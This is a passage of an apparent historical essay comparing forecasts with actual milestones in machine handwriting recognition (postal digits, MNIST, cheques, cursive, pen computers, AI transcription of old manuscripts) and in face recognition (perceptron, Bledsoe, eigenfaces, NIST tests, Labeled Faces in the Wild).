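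A network that misreads 5% of digits gets all five digits of a ZIP code right about 77% of the time, if its errors are independent. People made fewer errors. *Human Performance on the USPS Database* (2007) reports that four people misread an average of 2.37% of the same test digits, excluding four images with wrong labels. Jane Bromley and Eduard Säckinger of Bell Labs had earlier measured a human error rate of 2.5%, and another group measured 1.51%. By 1993 a method that Patrice Simard, LeCun and John Denker developed at Bell Labs had an error rate of about 2.5% on these digits, about the same as two of the three human estimates.

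People also do better on whole codes than their error rate on single digits suggests. At 2.37% per digit, they would misread about 11% of five-digit codes if errors were independent. When Scheessele and Chaaban (2008) showed four people whole handwritten ZIP codes, the average error rate was 3.44%, and one person with apparent lapses of attention made most of the mistakes. Without that person, the average was 1.61%. Differences between the images may explain some of the gap, but someone reading a whole code can also see how the writer forms other digits, and can use a clear 1 to tell whether the next stroke is a 7.

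### Forms from the 1990 Census

NIST organised two tests to find out what handwriting recognition systems could do for the Census Bureau and the tax authorities. *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* (Wilson, Geist and colleagues, 1996) describes both. In May 1992 the systems had to recognise separate hand-printed characters. More than half had error rates below 5% on digits and below 20% on lower-case letters. The best were about as accurate as people, and when they rejected the characters they classified with the least confidence, they were more accurate than people on the rest. Every system that relied on hand-coded rules did worse than those that learned from examples or used statistical models.

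In February 1994 the entrants did much worse when they had to read answers about people's industry and occupation from 1990 Census forms. Their error rates were between 40 and 80% per answer. The best system could reduce its error rate to 6.3%, but only by rejecting half of the answers.

Long answers explain part of this. A system that gets 95% of characters right would get every character of a 20-letter answer right only 36% of the time. But length does not explain all of it. Among the many organisations that took part in both tests, Wilson and colleagues found no correlation between error rates on separate characters in 1992 and error rates on fields in 1994, so the 1992 results would not have helped anyone predict which company would read census forms best. A form reader also has to find the answer, separate it into characters and compare the result with a list of likely words, and a mistake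 in one step can ruin the next. Some mistakes can be undone, for example by deliberately cutting the writing into too many pieces and letting a dictionary decide which ones belong together.

Wilson and colleagues thought commercial systems could still save money, because the systems only had to replace the first round of typing and people could correct the output. Companies that processed customers' bill payments were already doing this in 1996, at lower cost and with fewer errors than typing alone.

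### MNIST and the 0.2% estimate

NIST's training digits came from Census Bureau employees, and its test digits came from high school students, who wrote less neatly. A program could do badly on the test because it had never seen handwriting like the students'. The Bell Labs researchers mixed the two groups to make MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits that became the standard test for digit recognition.

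In a 1998 paper, LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner reported that a larger successor to the 1989 network misread 0.95% of the MNIST test digits. Adding artificially distorted copies of the training digits reduced this to 0.8%. The Bell Labs researchers put the human error rate at about 0.2%. In 2012 Dan Cireșan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported 0.23% for a committee of 35 networks, and other groups got below 0.2% in later years.

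Machines reached the human level on MNIST in about 2012, but the date is imprecise because the human error rate of 0.2% is an estimate. On the 10,000 test digits, that rate amounts to 20 mistakes, three fewer than the committee made. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller found that 15 of the test digits had the wrong label, so someone who read every digit correctly would have been given an error rate of 0.15%. The human error rate on the Buffalo digits was about ten times the MNIST estimate, mainly because those digits were harder to read. Wilson and colleagues had warned in 1996 that a researcher can learn almost nothing from a perfect result except that the test sample was easy for that machine.

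### Cheques and envelopes

Banks began using machines to read cheques before machines matched people on MNIST. A neural-network system from Bell Labs and NCR that read the amounts on cheques went into commercial use in June 1996 and was soon reading several million a day. A year earlier, the Bell Labs theorist Vladimir Vapnik had bet a colleague a dinner that nobody in their right mind would still be using such networks by 2005.

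The boundaries between digits were not marked in advance, so the system cut the amount in several possible ways and used a network to score each piece. It then chose the sequence of pieces with the best total score among those that made a valid amount. According to the 1998 paper by LeCun and his co-authors, such a machine became worth buying when it read 50% of cheques correctly, rejected 49% and misread 1%. Forty years earlier, IBM's planners had turned down a machine that rejected 20%. By the 1990s a bank could show rejected cheques to clerks on a screen, so each cheque the machine read correctly saved a clerk from typing the amount.

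The US Postal Service used the same division of labour. From 1992, if a sorting machine could not read an address, it printed a fluorescent barcode on the back of the envelope and sent an image to a remote centre, where a clerk typed the address. The letter waited until another machine used the barcode to match it with the result. Once this system existed, software could try each image before the clerks did, and it saved labour immediately with every address it could read.

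The software came largely from a University at Buffalo laboratory led by Sargur Srihari and funded by the Postal Service. It went into use in 1996 and 1997. After reading the ZIP code and house number, the program looked up which streets in that ZIP code had a house with that number, then chose the street name that best fitted the handwriting. It therefore did not have to read every letter of the name, which people often wrote in joined-up script. If no name fitted well enough, a clerk saw the image.

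The fall in the clerks' workload shows how well this worked. In 1997 the Postal Service had 55 remote centres, which handled about 19 billion images a year. By 2012 only two centres were left, handling about 2.4 billion. Total mail fell by only about a sixth over the same period, though personal letters, which are more often handwritten, probably fell by more. The New York Times reported in 2013 that the Postal Service's machines were reading about 98% of hand-addressed letters.

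### Dating the milestones

| Material | Demonstration | Test parity | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits written to the machine's rules | 1961 at a conference, 1964 in public | no shared test | 1966 to 1968, in offices and Japanese post offices |
| Separate digits in ordinary handwriting | 1989 | 1992 to 1993 on census and postal digits, about 2012 on MNIST | 1996, on cheques |
| Handwritten addresses on US mail | mid-1990s | no shared test | from 1997, with clerks reading the rejects |

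Banks were routinely using machines to read cheques about 16 years before programs matched people on MNIST, because a bank's machine could pass difficult cheques to a person, while a program taking the MNIST test had to answer every time. A forecaster who waited for parity on the test would have been much too late in predicting the use of machines on cheques. For census forms, treating the parity reached in 1992 as a sign that machines could do the job would have led to a prediction that was much too early.

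The choice of milestone matters just as much for Minot's 1959 forecast. His five years ran out in the same month that IBM's date reader opened to the public. He was therefore just in time if a demonstration on restricted handwriting counts, but about 32 years too early if the machine had to read ordinary people's digits every day.

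## Cursive handwriting and old manuscripts: what was predicted and what happened

In joined-up writing, unlike with separate digits, nothing marks where one letter ends and the next begins. In a cursive "minimum", for example, the pen makes fifteen short downstrokes in a row, which can be divided into letters in many ways. People choose the right division because they recognise the word. In 1973 the philosopher Kenneth Sayre described the circular problem this creates for a machine, and engineers named it after him. According to Wikipedia's *Sayre's paradox*, the usual statement is that a program cannot recognise a cursive word without dividing it into letters, and cannot divide it into letters without recognising it.

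Software that reads letters and diaries has to consider every word in the language, as well as names and misspellings, whereas the US Postal Service's address readers could narrow the choice to a few street names.

### The programs of the 1960s

Engineers had run into this difficulty well before Sayre described it. Staff writer Nilo Lindgren surveyed their work in IEEE Spectrum (1965). Several of the researchers had come from speech recognition, where a program also has to cut a continuous signal into units, and they hoped the problem would be easier to study in handwriting.

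Leon Harmon of Bell Telephone Laboratories tried to find the individual letters. His volunteers wrote carefully, without capitals, using a stylus whose movements a machine recorded. The program first located the easiest letters, such as those with tall strokes, low strokes, dots or crossbars. It then estimated the average width of a letter and used that to divide up the rest of the word. This worked badly when three or more letters like m, n, u and w appeared in a row.

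The first version of Harmon's program identified about 59% of letters. Better rules raised that to 87.4%, and a check on neighbouring letters raised it to 93.7%. The check relied on the fact that 42% of possible letter pairs never occur in English. When the program found an improbable pair, it replaced the letter that was probably wrong with the one that made the most common three-letter sequence. Even at 93.7%, more than a quarter of five-letter words would contain a mistake if errors were independent.

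Harmon's colleague Lawrence Frishkopf treated each word as a single shape instead of cutting it into letters. His program listed the points where the pen's path turned at the top, bottom, left or right, and compared this list with the lists for words in a dictionary. It identified about 30% of words when the same person wrote both the dictionary samples and the test words, and nearly 60% in one case where the writer also kept within set zones.

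L. D. Earnest of the Mitre Corporation placed fewer restrictions on the writer and used a vocabulary of about 10,000 common English words. His program counted the crossbars, tall strokes and low strokes in a word, looked up words of similar length with the same counts, and checked whether their features were in plausible positions. It took about 15 seconds per word and sometimes returned several answers, such as "battle", "bottle" and "kettle" for the same handwritten word. An early report put its success rate at about 60%.

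The highest word score came from Murray Eden and Paul Mermelstein at MIT, whose program recognised 91% of 100 samples. But it had been trained on those same samples, and the words used only nine different letters. The rate fell when the test samples differed from the training samples.

All these programs recorded the pen as it moved, so none of them could have read a letter that was already on paper. Lindgren noted that nobody had yet attempted handwriting without some restriction. The researchers' forecasts were correspondingly modest. Harmon fairly told Lindgren that most of the systems were little more than "laboratory toys". Earnest concluded that reliable recognition of cursive writing was "not out of the question". This turned out to be true, but Earnest gave no date, so the forecast could hardly have been proved wrong.

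Most of the researchers then turned to other problems. Brown and Ganapathy (1983) recall in *Preprocessing Techniques for Cursive Script Word Recognition* that many returned to work on speech in about 1965 and that interest in cursive stayed low for the next 15 years. Interest revived around 1980, as microprocessors made computing cheaper, but mostly inside companies that published little.

### Pen computers

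By 1991 some of those companies were ready to sell computers that people would write on. The best known was GO, a Californian start-up that Jerry Kaplan had co-founded in 1987 to build a notebook-like computer with a pen instead of a keyboard. A month after GO announced its operating system, PenPoint, the Los Angeles Times article *A Pen That Stands In for a PC Keyboard* predicted that pen computing would probably affect business life even more than the personal computer had.

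Sales forecasts followed. The president of GRiD, which already sold pen computers, took his forecast from a newsletter publisher, and the trade journal Pen-Based Computing called it "wildly optimistic". The other forecasts come from the Compute! magazine article *The return of the pen* (Leibs and Bixby, 1992).

| Forecaster | Published | Forecast for pen computers |
|---|---|---|
| GRiD's president | 1991 | 20 million sold worldwide within four years |
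| Dataquest, market researchers | April 1992 | about 3 million shipped in the US in 1995 |
| Tim Bajarin, industry consultant | April 1992 | 2 million sold a year by 1995 |
| Forrester and BIS, market researchers | April 1992 | about half of Bajarin's figure |

Dataquest expected about 41,000 American shipments in 1991, so shipments would have had to nearly triple every year for four years to reach its 1995 figure. Some insiders objected at the time, including Mike Daly of the pen-computer company PI Systems, who thought the industry's figures had always been unrealistic (quoted in Mansell-Lewis, *Special Report on Business Computing*).

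Forecasts about the technology itself disagreed. In May 1991, *Put It In Cursive Writing*, in Pen-Based Computing, quoted researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories who called the reading of unformatted script "a dream we are unlikely to see come true in the near future". The article itself suggested that neural networks might bring it sooner. In April 1992, Leibs and Bixby wrote that machines on sale could read only printed letters but that the ability to read script was "only a few years away". Owners of GO's system also had to spend 60 to 90 minutes training it on their own printing.

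PenPoint went on sale in April 1992. According to Pen-Based Computing's *Startup* (1995), a review of Kaplan's memoir, investors put more than $75 million into GO. AT&T bought the company in January 1994 and closed it that July, along with EO, the hardware business GO had spun off.

Apple released its Newton MessagePad in August 1993 and advertised that it could turn handwriting into type. Apple reported 50,000 sales by the end of September. LINK Resources' *1993 Market for Smart Handheld Devices up 30%* (1994) estimated that suppliers shipped 160,000 devices of this kind in the last five months of 1993, some of which may still have been in shops. LINK expected shipments of 539,000 in 1995, far below the forecasts circulating two years earlier, although its figure covered a narrower class of machine. The Newton's handwriting recognition disappointed buyers, and the Science Museum Group's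 *Apple Newton MessagePad, 1993* lists this among the reasons for its commercial failure. Apple discontinued it in February 1998.

The best available figures for what people bought instead are from 1996. Mobile Insights' *Industrial Tablets Capture 64% of $ 1.7 Billion U.S. Handheld Market in 1996* (1996) forecast that American companies would spend $1.1 billion on rugged tablets that year, at an average of $2,250 each. That is about 490,000 machines, a sixth of what Dataquest had forecast for 1995. The tablets were for jobs like checking in rental cars and counting supermarket stock, where workers mostly ticked boxes. Dataquest counted 1.6 million handheld computers of all kinds worldwide in 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hand-Held Computer Shipments Up 29%* (1997).

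Just over half of those were Pilots, made by U.S. Robotics. Owners had to learn Graffiti, a simplified alphabet in which nearly every letter is a single stroke, and write the letters one at a time, because the Pilot did not try to read ordinary handwriting. IBM had made the same compromise in the 1960s. Thirty years later, the Pilot outsold the machine that tried to read ordinary handwriting.

In October 1995, Bajarin told The Christian Science Monitor (*Pen-Computers Find Niche Market*) that pen computing had been "totally over-hyped" as a mass market. It is less clear how much of the failure was due to handwriting recognition. Tech Monitor had warned that one forecast of nearly 85% annual growth depended on whether programs for reading cursive worked in practice. But *The Bright Future of Pen Computing*, a July 1994 article in Pen-Based Computing, argued that even flawless recognition would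 probably not have saved the industry, because the products rarely solved a problem that customers had. The sales forecasts relied on guesses about both technology and demand, and both may have been wrong. The Bell Labs researchers' prediction, which made no claim about demand, was right.

### Reading without cutting first

Researchers got around Sayre's paradox by having programs find the letters and the word at the same time. *Offline Cursive Handwriting* (Vinciarelli, 2003) describes how hidden Markov models, a statistical method already common in speech recognition, came to dominate the field, until few researchers still tried to cut words into letters first.

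*Off-Line Cursive Script Recognition Based on Continuous Density HMM*, by Vinciarelli and Luettin, describes a version in which a narrow window slides across the image of a word and the program turns each strip into a list of measurements. Each letter's model is a short chain of states, which might correspond to the left, middle and right of an "a". Each state has a probability of producing any given list of measurements, and a probability of giving way to the next state when the window moves on. The model of a word is the models of its letters joined end to end.

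Call the measurements of the strips *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, and suppose that a candidate word *y* assigns them to the states *s*₁ to *s*ₜ. The probability of the strips and that assignment is a product over all the strips:

$$P(x, s \mid y) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(s_i \mid s_{i-1})\,P(x_i \mid s_i)$$

The program looks for the assignment that makes this product largest. It does the same for every candidate word and weights each result by how likely the word is in the language. The best assignment also gives the boundaries between letters, so nobody has to place them beforehand.

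With one state per letter, there are 55 ways to divide 12 strips among the three letters of "cat", and about 15 billion ways to divide 100 strips among eight letters. The program avoids trying them all by working from left to right and keeping, at each strip, only the best way of having reached each letter. This takes about 800 steps for the longer word.

The main weakness is that the formula assumes each strip depends only on the current state. In handwriting, a letter's shape depends on its neighbours and on the writer's habits. Recurrent neural networks handle this better because they carry information from one position in the line to the next, and can do so in both directions.

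A training method called connectionist temporal classification lets such networks learn from lines of handwriting and their text, without anyone marking where each letter is. At each position, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a "blank", which means that no letter starts there. The program turns a sequence of these symbols into text by merging repeats and then deleting blanks. If a dash stands for a blank, both "cc-aat" and "c-a-tt" become "cat", but "better" needs a blank between its two t's to keep them from merging. During training, the program adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to the correct text and adjusts the weights to increase the total.

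In 2008 Alex Graves and Jürgen Schmidhuber combined this method with a network that took in the raw pixels. Neither could read Arabic, but *Offline Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* reports 91.4% accuracy on material from an international Arabic competition, against 87.2% for the winner, or about a third fewer errors. The network only had to choose from a fixed list, because the material consisted of the names of Tunisian towns.

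A year later, Plötz and Fink wrote in a survey of Markov models for handwriting that machines still hardly matched the human ability to read. Half a century earlier, Minot had written that reading handwriting automatically needed mostly an economic push.

### Old manuscripts

Historians had been waiting for most of that time. In 1968 the archaeologist R. S. Morgan hoped that scholars would soon be able to feed texts into a machine. Old manuscripts are harder to read by machine than modern notes because the ink fades or shows through the page, the spelling varies, and few readers know the older scripts well enough to provide training examples. According to Fischer (2020), systems for historical documents learn letters rather than whole words because a model of a word needs several examples of that word, while a model of a letter can learn from every word that contains it. Letter models can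 also help to read words that no dictionary lists.

Transkribus, the best known of the systems built to read old manuscripts, has a character error rate of about 8% on English handwriting it hasn't been trained on, and gets about one word in five wrong. If a user supplies dozens of transcribed pages in similar handwriting, the character error rate falls to about 3%. Transcribing those pages is worth the effort for a long run of letters by one writer, but not for a box of papers by fifty different people.

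These figures come from Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, which the historian Mark Humphries published in November 2025. Humphries and a colleague, Lianne Leddy, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, on their private set of 50 English-language documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, about 10,000 words long. The set included letters, legal papers, minutes and journals from Britain and North America. They had the model transcribe each document ten times and told it to keep the original spelling, capitals and punctuation.

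They scored the results in two ways. The strict score counted every difference from the correct text except extra spaces, special formatting and the style of quotation marks. The modified score left out differences that rarely affect the meaning, mainly in punctuation and capital letters.

| Reader | Material | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transkribus, untrained | English manuscripts | about 8% | about 20% |
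| Transkribus, trained on similar pages | manuscripts | about 3% | 6 to 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, strict score | the 50 documents | 1.67% | 4.42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, modified score | the 50 documents | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| University students | typewritten text | 12 to 21% | not given |
| Novice typists | typewritten text | 3.2% | not given |
| Experienced typists | typewritten text | 0.95% | not given |

People often repeat a lower figure for Gemini, 0.56%, which comes from an earlier test by Humphries of a model Google had not yet released, not from the test of 50 documents.

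The typists' error rates are the best available baseline for expert transcription, but none of the people in those studies was reading handwriting. Experienced typists had error rates of 0.4 to 1.9%, and one exceptional typist reached about 0.23%. Humphries treats these rates as the lowest to expect for handwriting, since it is harder to copy than type, but a historian who reads slowly and checks the result against the page can do better than a typist working at speed. Commercial transcription services guarantee an error rate of 1% on legible text. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was between those of the novice and experienced typists on the strict score, and it beat the commercial guarantee only on the more lenient score.

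It was also much more accurate than its competitors. On the same documents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a strict character error rate of 4.28%, and OpenAI's model had one of 16.81%. Eighteen months earlier, Gemini 1.5 had got about one word in five wrong. Humphries took the result as support for Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat specialised ones, and predicted that within a few years historians would be able to transcribe documents with similar accuracy in whatever language they work in.

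The remaining errors differed from a typist's. About 61% of them replaced the original text with something more common, such as a modern spelling or a capital where the writer had used a small letter. Only 6% involved names and numbers, but those may matter more to a historian. The rest of a sentence doesn't show whether the writer meant 1765 or 1766. Humphries found no invented passages in any of the ten runs. One reader of the newsletter had seen Gemini skip whole lines, substitute words and struggle with notes in the margins. Another had good results with clear French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese writing, and thought the difficulty of the script mattered more than the language. That reader doubted that general models would soon overtake Transkribus on the hardest scripts.

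The digital historian Dan Cohen tested handwriting recognition on three letters in the same month, and in *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition* (Cohen, 2025) he declared one of the hardest problems in the field finally solved. The first test was an 1850 letter from the mathematician George Boole to his sister. Transkribus turned "All goes in the usual monotonous way" into "Ale gres in the usual Monotonous way", while Gemini 3 Pro got the sentence right and worked out that the right-hand page came first. Cohen called Gemini's transcription perfect, but it contains a stray "[try]" after "occasionally", which Gemini marked as doubtful. The "[try]" is probably the end of that word, which was split across two lines.

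Gemini also did well on a 1799 letter to Alexander Hamilton, but volunteers have been transcribing that letter's archive online, so the text may have been in the model's training data. The last test was a letter by Jane Austen, who had turned the page sideways and written across her own lines to save paper. Gemini read most of the horizontal text and some phrases of the text crossing it, and indicated where it could not continue.

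### Comparing several readings

Humphries returned to the same 50 documents in 2026, in Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*. Having one model correct another's transcription had worked well with older models, but the newer ones introduced about as many errors as they removed.

Comparing independent readings worked better. Apart from capitals and punctuation, Gemini 3 Pro's transcription contained 139 wrong words, or about three per page. Humphries had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe the same images and flagged the 374 places, about 4% of the text, where either differed from Gemini 3 Pro's transcription. A person who checked these places against the images would find 106 of the 139 errors, or 76%. Correcting those errors reduced the modified character error rate to 0.23% and the strict one to 1.25%.

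More than two-thirds of the flags were false alarms, but checking each took only a few seconds. In the 33 errors that remained, all three models had misread the word in the same way. In about a third of these, the models had corrected the writer's spelling, for example by reading "Mooss" as "Moose". The voting systems in the Nevada tests had a similar limit.

The method needs a second model nearly as good as the first, which may not exist for languages other than English. A reader building a similar tool for Polish manuscripts reported that no other model came close to Gemini, which left only two Gemini models to compare. The same reader worried about relying on a commercial product that its owner can withdraw. Another reader pointed out that Google had already shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro that set the original record.

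## Faces: what was predicted and what happened

Two of the earliest forecasts about machines and faces described the same device, a computer that would recognise people and say their names.

On 7 July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. *The machine that learned too early* (2026), an essay on the episode, attributes to Rosenblatt the claim that future perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. The New York Times printed that forecast the next day, but it wrote only "it was predicted" without saying by whom, so the forecast may have come from Rosenblatt or from a Navy official. In the demonstration, an IBM computer simulating a perceptron learned only to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, which took about 50 attempts.

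Rosenblatt (1958) wrote more cautiously in the laboratory's magazine that summer. He thought a perceptron could in principle distinguish classes of shapes such as letters, human profiles and types of aircraft. But he listed human faces among the complex problems that laboratory models had yet to attempt, and he expected no practical applications in the immediate future. He wrote that the next stage might take two years or ten, but he did not define that stage, so his forecast cannot be checked.

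Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher teaches the perceptron to tell men from women by projecting slides of faces and pressing a switch marked "wrong" or "right" after each answer. The machine classified George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair. Even if it had made no mistakes, it would only have been sorting faces into two groups, which is much simpler than recognizing people and calling out their names.

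### Bledsoe's ten faces

The mathematician Woody Bledsoe had much the same idea around 1960. In *I Had a Dream* (1986), he recalled a daydream about a computer companion with eyes and ears. It included a small camera on his glasses and an earplug that would whisper the names of friends he met in the street (Raviv 2020, *The Secret History of Facial Recognition*).

Bledsoe ran a small company in Palo Alto, Panoramic Research. In January 1963 he proposed a first step towards face recognition by computer to a client that turned out to be a front for the CIA. *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (Bledsoe, 1963) described a deliberately simplified problem. The computer would store high-resolution photographs of ten people, all taken from the same angle, and then have to recognise new photographs of them. "Soon one would hope to extend the number of persons to thousands," Bledsoe wrote. The client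 agreed within a month.

He began with a method he and a colleague had invented for reading print. It placed a letter on a grid, marked each cell as empty or filled, grouped the cells at random and calculated a score from the groups. Most Qs therefore received similar scores. For faces, a scanner turned each photograph into tens of thousands of points, each with one of four levels of brightness, and a program divided the picture into random patches and scored those.

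After 13 months the team had not taught the computer to recognise a single face. In a report of March 1964, Bledsoe blamed hair, expressions and ageing, and concluded that recognising a large sample of people was "beyond the state of the art". He corrected the forecast unusually promptly and frankly, though he had the most to lose by doing so.

Bledsoe then tried to describe a face by the positions of its parts. In 1965 his team wrote a program to find noses and lips from patterns of light and dark. It mostly failed, so they had people find the features instead. Bledsoe's teenage son and a friend took 22 measurements of each face in 122 photographs of about 50 people, such as the width of the mouth and the length of the ear. The computer matched every set of measurements to the right photograph. For a larger experiment, students used a stylus and an electronic tablet to mark the features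 in about 2,000 photographs, at about 40 an hour. Wayman's *A (condensed) Modern History of Biometric Testing in the US* lists the resulting 1966 report as covering 40,000 comparisons. The program still had trouble with smiles, and it could not match photographs of Bledsoe from 1945 and 1965.

In 1967 Bledsoe and Peter Hart of the Stanford Research Institute compared the method with people. They used two newsprint-quality photographs each of about 400 white men and marked 46 points on every photograph. A program turned each head to face forwards, scaled it by the distance between the pupils and looked for the closest match. Three people did the same job on sets of 100 faces, and the fastest took six hours. The computer took about three minutes on a similar task, excluding the marking, which would have taken two and a half hours for 100 photographs at the earlier rate of 40 an hour. The people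 coped better with turned heads and poor pictures, but the computer coped much better with ageing. Bledsoe and Hart concluded that the machine dominated, or nearly dominated, the humans.

Their sponsor kept the paper secret, so other researchers could not build on it. In 1970 Bledsoe learned that Leon Harmon of Bell Laboratories, who had worked on cursive writing in the 1960s, was planning a face study. Bledsoe privately predicted that by 1975 Harmon, if he worked hard, would be almost ten years behind him. Harmon's work made the cover of Scientific American a few years later.

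### Taking the person out

Takeo Kanade of Kyoto University automated the step that Bledsoe had left to students. According to Raviv, he had 850 digitised photographs, mostly of visitors to the 1970 World's Fair in Japan, a rare resource at the time. His 1973 program reduced a photograph to a drawing of its edges. It then moved a narrow strip over the drawing and counted the dark points inside it, since the counts rise and fall in a typical way at the eyes, nose and mouth. If the program could not find a feature where it was expected from the position of the previous one, it went back and searched again. From the positions it calculated 16 ratios, angles and similar measures and compared them with those of known faces.

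Kanade tested identification on 20 people, with one photograph of each in the database and another to recognise, and the program got 15 right. Six years after Bledsoe and Hart's work, a machine could do the whole job without human help, but it was tested on only a twentieth as many people.

Eigenfaces, which Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland of MIT published in 1991, skip the nose and mouth and treat the photograph as one long list of brightness values. The method works out the average face in a set of training photographs, then finds the patterns of light and dark that account for most of the differences between the photographs. These patterns look like ghostly faces, which is where the name comes from. To describe a new photograph *x*, the program subtracts the average face *m* and measures how strongly each pattern *u*ₖ is present in what remains:

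$$w_k = u_k \cdot (x - m)$$

Turk and Pentland used seven patterns, so a picture of 65,536 points became seven numbers. The program compared these with the seven numbers for each known person and picked the person whose numbers had the smallest squared difference. On about 2,500 pictures of 16 people, it was right 96% of the time when only the lighting changed, 85% when the head tilted and 64% when the face changed size in the picture. Turk and Pentland claimed, accurately, that their method was fast and simple and worked well in a constrained environment. They did not predict when machines would handle harder pictures.

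### Comparing two photographs, 1993 to 2006

Tests on sixteen or twenty people were too small to show how well the systems worked, and every laboratory used its own photographs. In 1993 the US Defense Department began a programme called FERET, which collected a shared set of face photographs and tested software from different groups on it. NIST later took over the testing, and Jonathon Phillips remained in charge.

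The best-known results from these tests are for verification, and they are false reject rates at a false accept rate of 0.1%, meaning that the system wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of different people. *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007) gives rates of 79% for 1993, 54% for 1997 and 20% for 2002. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues) explains these figures and adds those for 2006.

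| Year | False reject rate at a 0.1% false accept rate | Program | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 79% | eigenfaces, with a person marking the eyes | FERET, studio lighting, taken on different days |
| 1997 | 54% | University of Southern California, fully automatic | the same |
| 2002 | 20% | the three best commercial programs | US visa photographs |
| 2006 | 2.6% | Toshiba | the same visa photographs |
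| 2006 | 0.8% | Neven Vision | high-resolution studio photographs |

The test photographs changed twice during this period. The 1993 figure is also a reconstruction, since the testers ran a later copy of the eigenface method on photographs collected afterwards. The drops from 1993 to 1997 and from 20% to 2.6% are fair comparisons, because each compares programs tested on the same pictures. The fall to 0.8% is partly due to better pictures. Phillips and colleagues ran one old-fashioned program, a relative of eigenfaces, on all the sets, and it missed 80% of true pairs among the visa photographs but only 39% among the new studio photographs. So the popular summary, that errors fell a hundredfold in 13 years, is true of the best score each year but not of any one task.

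Error rates depend on the threshold as much as on the photographs. When NIST announced the 2002 results, it reported that the best programs verified 90% of people at a 1% false accept rate (Cover Pages, *Commerce's NIST Reports Significant Advances Made in Facial Recognition Technology*, 2003). That is a 10% false reject rate, half the 20% in the table, because the looser threshold accepted ten times as many false pairs. NIST also reported that results on outdoor photographs were only about half as good as on indoor ones.

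### The two per cent target

After the 2002 test, NIST set developers a goal that was more precise than any forecast by Rosenblatt or Bledsoe. The goal of the Face Recognition Grand Challenge was to cut errors from 20% to 2% while keeping the false accept rate at 0.1%. Phillips, Flynn and colleagues wrote in *Preliminary Face Recognition Grand Challenge Results* that NIST would measure this in its next vendor test, in 2006. Researchers received 50,000 recordings to practise on, including pairs of studio photographs, pairs of one studio photograph and one taken in a hallway or outdoors, and three-dimensional scans.

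By January 2005 the best entrant verified 99% of the studio pairs, though the median was 91%. Because the entrants had calculated their own scores on pictures they already had, Phillips and colleagues wrote only that the goal was likely to be met. The 2006 test used photographs the developers had never seen. Four programs had false reject rates below 2% on studio pictures from the University of Notre Dame, and NIST announced success.

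That verdict holds for those pictures. The 2% target covered frontal faces under controlled lighting, and NIST had three sets that fitted the description. At Notre Dame, 336 people, nearly all of them students, were photographed with a six-megapixel camera, with no more than eight months between two photographs of the same person. The best program missed 0.8%. On a similar set from Sandia National Laboratories, the best program came close to the target, missing slightly over 2%. On the visa photographs, which were small, heavily compressed and up to three years apart, the best program missed 2.6%. The target was a tenfold cut from a 20% error rate measured on those visa photographs, so on the original material the field improved nearly eightfold and narrowly missed the target. The target fixed the error rates and the test in advance but not the photographs, so whether the field met it depends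 on which set is used.

Uncontrolled lighting made a much bigger difference. When one photograph in each pair came from a hallway or similar setting, the best programs missed 11% at Notre Dame and 13% at Sandia, even though people were still facing the camera and cooperating.

The 2006 test also compared programs with people for the first time. Twenty-six undergraduates at the University of Texas at Dallas saw 80 pairs of faces for two seconds each and rated how sure they were that the two matched. One program did better than the students and two did about as well. Jackson's article reported that the best programs "were more accurate than humans", leaving out the words "on unfamiliar faces" from the researchers' version. People are much better with faces they know. The result is also hard to interpret because the testers chose pairs that had fooled about half the programs, leaving out the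 easiest and the hardest. Even counting only their most confident matches, the students accepted 5% of false pairs. NIST judged the programs at a rate of 0.1%, so the experiment couldn't show whether people or programs would do better at that rate.

### Photographs from the news

Programs that did well on studio photographs could still fail on ordinary pictures, so in 2007 researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst published a harder set. Labeled Faces in the Wild contains 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, with uncontrolled lighting, poses and expressions. Its standard test has 6,000 pairs of photographs, half showing the same person. Guessing scores 50% on this test, and Eigenfaces scored 60%.

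Scores rose to about 85% in 2009 and 95% in 2013. In 2014 Facebook reported 97.35% for DeepFace, and in 2015 Google reported 99.63% for FaceNet. FaceNet made 22 mistakes in 6,000 pairs, and Google's researchers attributed five of them to wrong labels in the test.

The human score usually used for comparison is 97.5%, which Neeraj Kumar and colleagues at Columbia University measured in 2009 using pictures cropped tightly around the face. People scored 99.2% when they saw the whole picture, and still scored 94% when the face was blacked out and only hair, clothes and background remained. Some of these pairs are therefore easy for reasons that have little to do with faces, and whether machines passed people in 2014 or 2015 depends on whether the human score comes from cropped or whole pictures.

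Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, called the benchmark an easy task because it tests whether two photos show the same person and allows a very high rate of false matches. A program that wrongly accepts one stranger in 300 can score above 99% on it but would be useless for picking a few wanted people out of an airport crowd.

In 2018, Phillips and an international team published a more demanding comparison, using 20 difficult pairs of faces. Their subjects included forensic examiners, who compare faces for courts. The examiners could take as much time as they needed over three months. A program from 2015 did about as well as students, and one from 2017 did about as well as the examiners. Twenty pairs is a small test, but it is the best evidence that machines reached expert level with unfamiliar faces. By that evidence they did so in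 2017, eleven years after the headlines about 2006.

### Searching a database, 2010 to 2026

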